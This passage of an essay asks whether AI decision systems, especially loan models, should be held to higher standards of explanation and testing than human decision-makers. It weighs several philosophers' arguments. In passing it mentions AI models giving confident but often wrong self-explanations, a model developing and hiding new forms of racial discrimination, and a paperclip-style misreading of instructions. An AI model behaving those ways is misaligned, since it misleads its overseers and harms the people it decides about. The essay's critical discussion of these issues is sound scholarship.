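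Training of this general kind doesn't always help. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own odd behaviour, then gave the explanations to five other models, which had to predict how edits to the prompt would change that behaviour. The trained explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. Lending is closer to the narrow, repeated tasks on which Pres and colleagues succeeded, so a lender might get better results but would have to test whether it did.

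### The crashed plane and the dog detector

Even if a machine gave reasons as good as a person's, it might differ from people in some other way that justifies asking for more explanation. Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, start from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor misreported the angle of the Boeing 737 Max, and the automatic stability system pushed the nose down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the plane was going up and "decided" to correct this. That is the kind of reason people give, but it doesn't help prevent another crash. To do that, engineers need to know that the design relied heavily on a single sensor.

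Günther and Kasirzadeh accept that such explanations matter for people too. If a neurological disorder makes someone shout obscenities, the disorder explains the shouting better than any wish to insult people. But scientists can rarely trace a human decision through the brain, whereas engineers can often trace a program's output through its design and then change the design. Günther and Kasirzadeh hold that decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, so machines should meet a higher standard because more transparency is feasible for them.

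A defender of equal standards could accept the principle and deny that it is a double standard. Crash investigators already examine a pilot's training, health and hours of sleep, so with both pilots and machines they investigate beyond the reasons given, as far as they can. But a refused loan applicant may have no use for details of the machine's design. The two sides then disagree more about who needs which explanation than about the standard.

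Günther and Kasirzadeh's other argument concerns networks with no humanly recognisable reasons to report. They imagine one that detects dogs in pictures and relies on a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x represents the colour of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief about dogs, so they think only an explanation of the design is left.

This argument seems weaker. Few people would find the formula enlightening. If a network can't give ordinary reasons, it fails the standard people meet, but that doesn't show it should meet a higher one. People can't say how they recognise a dog either. In the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*, the neural-network researcher Geoffrey Hinton makes a similar point about a written number, which people and networks can both read without being able to explain how. Researchers have since found some recognisable features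 inside networks, such as the one for Texas.

### Strange errors and repeated ones

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, is willing to grant that machines are as transparent as people, but argues that what remains hidden in a machine is more dangerous. Human thinking is largely hidden too, but it evolved slowly and works much the same way in everyone, while AI systems change fast and differ in their data and goals. Some theorists fear that a powerful AI might turn the universe into paper clips as a strange way of following its instructions, which no human official would choose to do. A less extreme worry is that a model could develop new forms of racial discrimination, and new ways of hiding them, while people's racism tends to be predictable.

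Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, mentions a real error of this unfamiliar kind. Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and cars slowed down on the highway. Human drivers also make many mistakes at traffic lights, but they don't mistake the moon for a traffic light.

Hill does not measure how uniform people's hidden reasoning is, and a defender could say that loan officers vary a good deal. A fixed model is also more stable in some ways than an officer, whose judgment can shift after reading an excellent application. How worrying hidden reasoning is depends on the system. A model that sees only a job and savings can behave unexpectedly in far fewer ways than an agent that reads correspondence and uses software tools. Hill would also refuse to entrust decisions to people whose hidden reasoning was that varied and unpredictable, so the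 conclusion does not rest on a prejudice against machines.

A model also repeats its mistakes. Suppose the lender meant to give 20 points for a steady job and someone typed 15. Everyone with a job but no savings then scores 65 instead of 70, and the lender refuses them all. If a quarter of its 40,000 applicants are in this position, it wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 100 loan officers each handled 400 files instead, and one made the same mistake, the lender would wrongly refuse about 100 people, some of whom might succeed with another officer.

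Zerilli and colleagues doubt that this makes machines special. A supreme court's ruling binds a whole country, and some office-holders can send an army to war. They think higher stakes call for more transparency, whoever decides. Their reply is good in principle, but the critics would still get much of what they want in practice, because a model that handles every application affects far more people than one officer does. The stakes also depend on how many people one counts. Being refused a €10 phone contract is a minor matter for one person, but the formula behind the refusal may affect everyone the credit agency scores.

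Another objection is that nobody can fine or imprison an algorithm. Zerilli and colleagues answer that penalties exist because people have motives to misbehave, which machines lack. This answer overlooks the company that chose the model. The company may gain from a rule that unfairly turns away good customers, for example if they cost more to serve. An outsider may need an explanation to discover that rule.

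### Proven reliability instead of an explanation

Some philosophers think that machines need not explain their decisions if they are reliable enough, and Buijsman describes several versions of this view. Durán and Jongsma hold that a doctor may trust a drug dose recommended by software if a reliable process produced it. They would still reject a program that guessed from photographs who was a criminal, even if it scored well on tests, because experts have no reason to think faces reveal criminality. London points out that doctors have often used treatments without knowing why they work, and that patients suffer if hospitals choose a system that is easier to explain but less accurate.

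Hinton asks us to choose between a surgeon who can explain the operation and a machine that succeeds more often but cannot explain how it works. Suppose the surgeon cures 80 percent of patients and the machine cures 90 percent, so ten more of every 100 patients would recover with the machine. Most people would surely want the machine, and a rule forbidding it because it could not explain itself would be hard to defend to the ten patients it would have cured.

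The example is persuasive partly because the success rates are assumed to be known and to apply to this patient. A machine that cures 90 percent of patients overall might cure 98 percent of one group, making up four-fifths of patients, and only 58 percent of the rest. If the surgeon cures 80 percent of both groups, a patient in the smaller group should choose the surgeon. Separate success rates for the two groups would show this without any explanation of the machine, but somebody would first have to think of comparing those groups, and an explanation might give them the idea.

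Surgery also has advantages that lending lacks. A hospital finds out whether its patients recover and wants them to, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, and its interests differ from theirs. Patients can choose the machine, but loan applicants usually have no say in which model the lender uses.

The machine in Hinton's example also works alone, whereas many real systems advise a person, whose final decision may be less accurate than the advice. Buijsman cites an experiment in which people tried to spot deceptive hotel reviews. They were right 55.5 percent of the time without help and 53.9 percent with advice from an AI that was 86 percent accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 recruiters each evaluated 44 job candidates. Those who used a system that was 85 percent accurate did worse than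 those who used one that was 75 percent accurate, apparently because they made less effort.

Buijsman thinks good explanations would help people judge when to rely on a system, but admits that the usual kinds have made little difference so far. In a more encouraging study, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either answers alone or answers with explanations. When the chatbot became less accurate, those who saw only the answers relied on it as much as before. Buijsman also accepts that if an opaque system produces better results despite all these problems, its results give no reason to reject it, and Hinton's machine is such a system.

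Others would ask for a justification instead of a causal account. When a doctor and a patient choose a treatment, they mainly need to know why it suits the patient. Suppose software recommended it partly because of the patient's postcode, which is correlated with a relevant fact about their health. Learning about the postcode wouldn't help them much, but an argument based on the patient's symptoms and wishes would, and they could check it against what they know.

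A lender could have a good reason for every refusal and still treat people unequally. In Norvig's example, a lack of collateral may be a good reason to refuse a loan, even if the lender would have approved a white applicant with no more collateral. Krishnan, another of the philosophers Buijsman discusses, replies that people can detect discrimination from the pattern of outcomes without explaining any single decision. This is Norvig's check on many decisions. Finding out which applicants would have got the loan but for their race still requires changing the race recorded in each file, along with anything that stands in for it, and running the model again.

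### A higher standard for what can be rerun

According to MIT Sloan, Hinton observed that many copies of one AI model can run on different hardware and do exactly the same thing. A lender can therefore rerun the version that refused an applicant with a thousand different changes to her file, without any run affecting the next. A loan officer can't be tested this way because he would remember the file, and he would also have a right to object to intrusive tests. Günther and Kasirzadeh mention in passing that people's right to privacy, which machines lack, might justify a double standard.

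Machines can be tested in ways people can't, which is a reason to ask more of them even if their explanations are no worse than people's and their errors no stranger. Airlines install flight recorders even though no device can record a pilot's thoughts. Similarly, if a lender can easily test whether a different savings balance would have changed a system's decision, it should run the test, even though it couldn't have tested a loan officer the same way.

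Zerilli and colleagues set this possibility aside. They would accept stricter rules for machines that became much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, but they did not extend this to explanation because they knew of nobody who had argued that machines could be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh have since made that argument. Zerilli and colleagues also worry that strict rules will keep useful systems out of the areas that need them most. That worry applies much less to a demand for reruns, which work even on a network nobody understands, than to a demand for complete insight into a network's workings. Reruns would require the lender, or the supplier that runs its model, to keep old versions of the model and the exact inputs, and to let a regulator use them.

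Rerunning a decision with one fact changed is less conclusive for language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose a chatbot approves a loan applicant in 30 of 100 runs on her original file and in 90 of 100 when savings are added to it. Savings clearly affect the chatbot's decisions, but the lender can't be certain that they would have changed the result of the run that refused her.

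Defenders of equal standards can still fairly complain that institutions do little to test people. A bank could test its loan officers for bias about accents and look for patterns across thousands of their past decisions, as Norvig wanted to do for machines. These tests are slower and cruder than rerunning a model, but they don't require access to anyone's brain, so feasibility doesn't fully explain why a bank would audit its software every month and never audit its loan officers.
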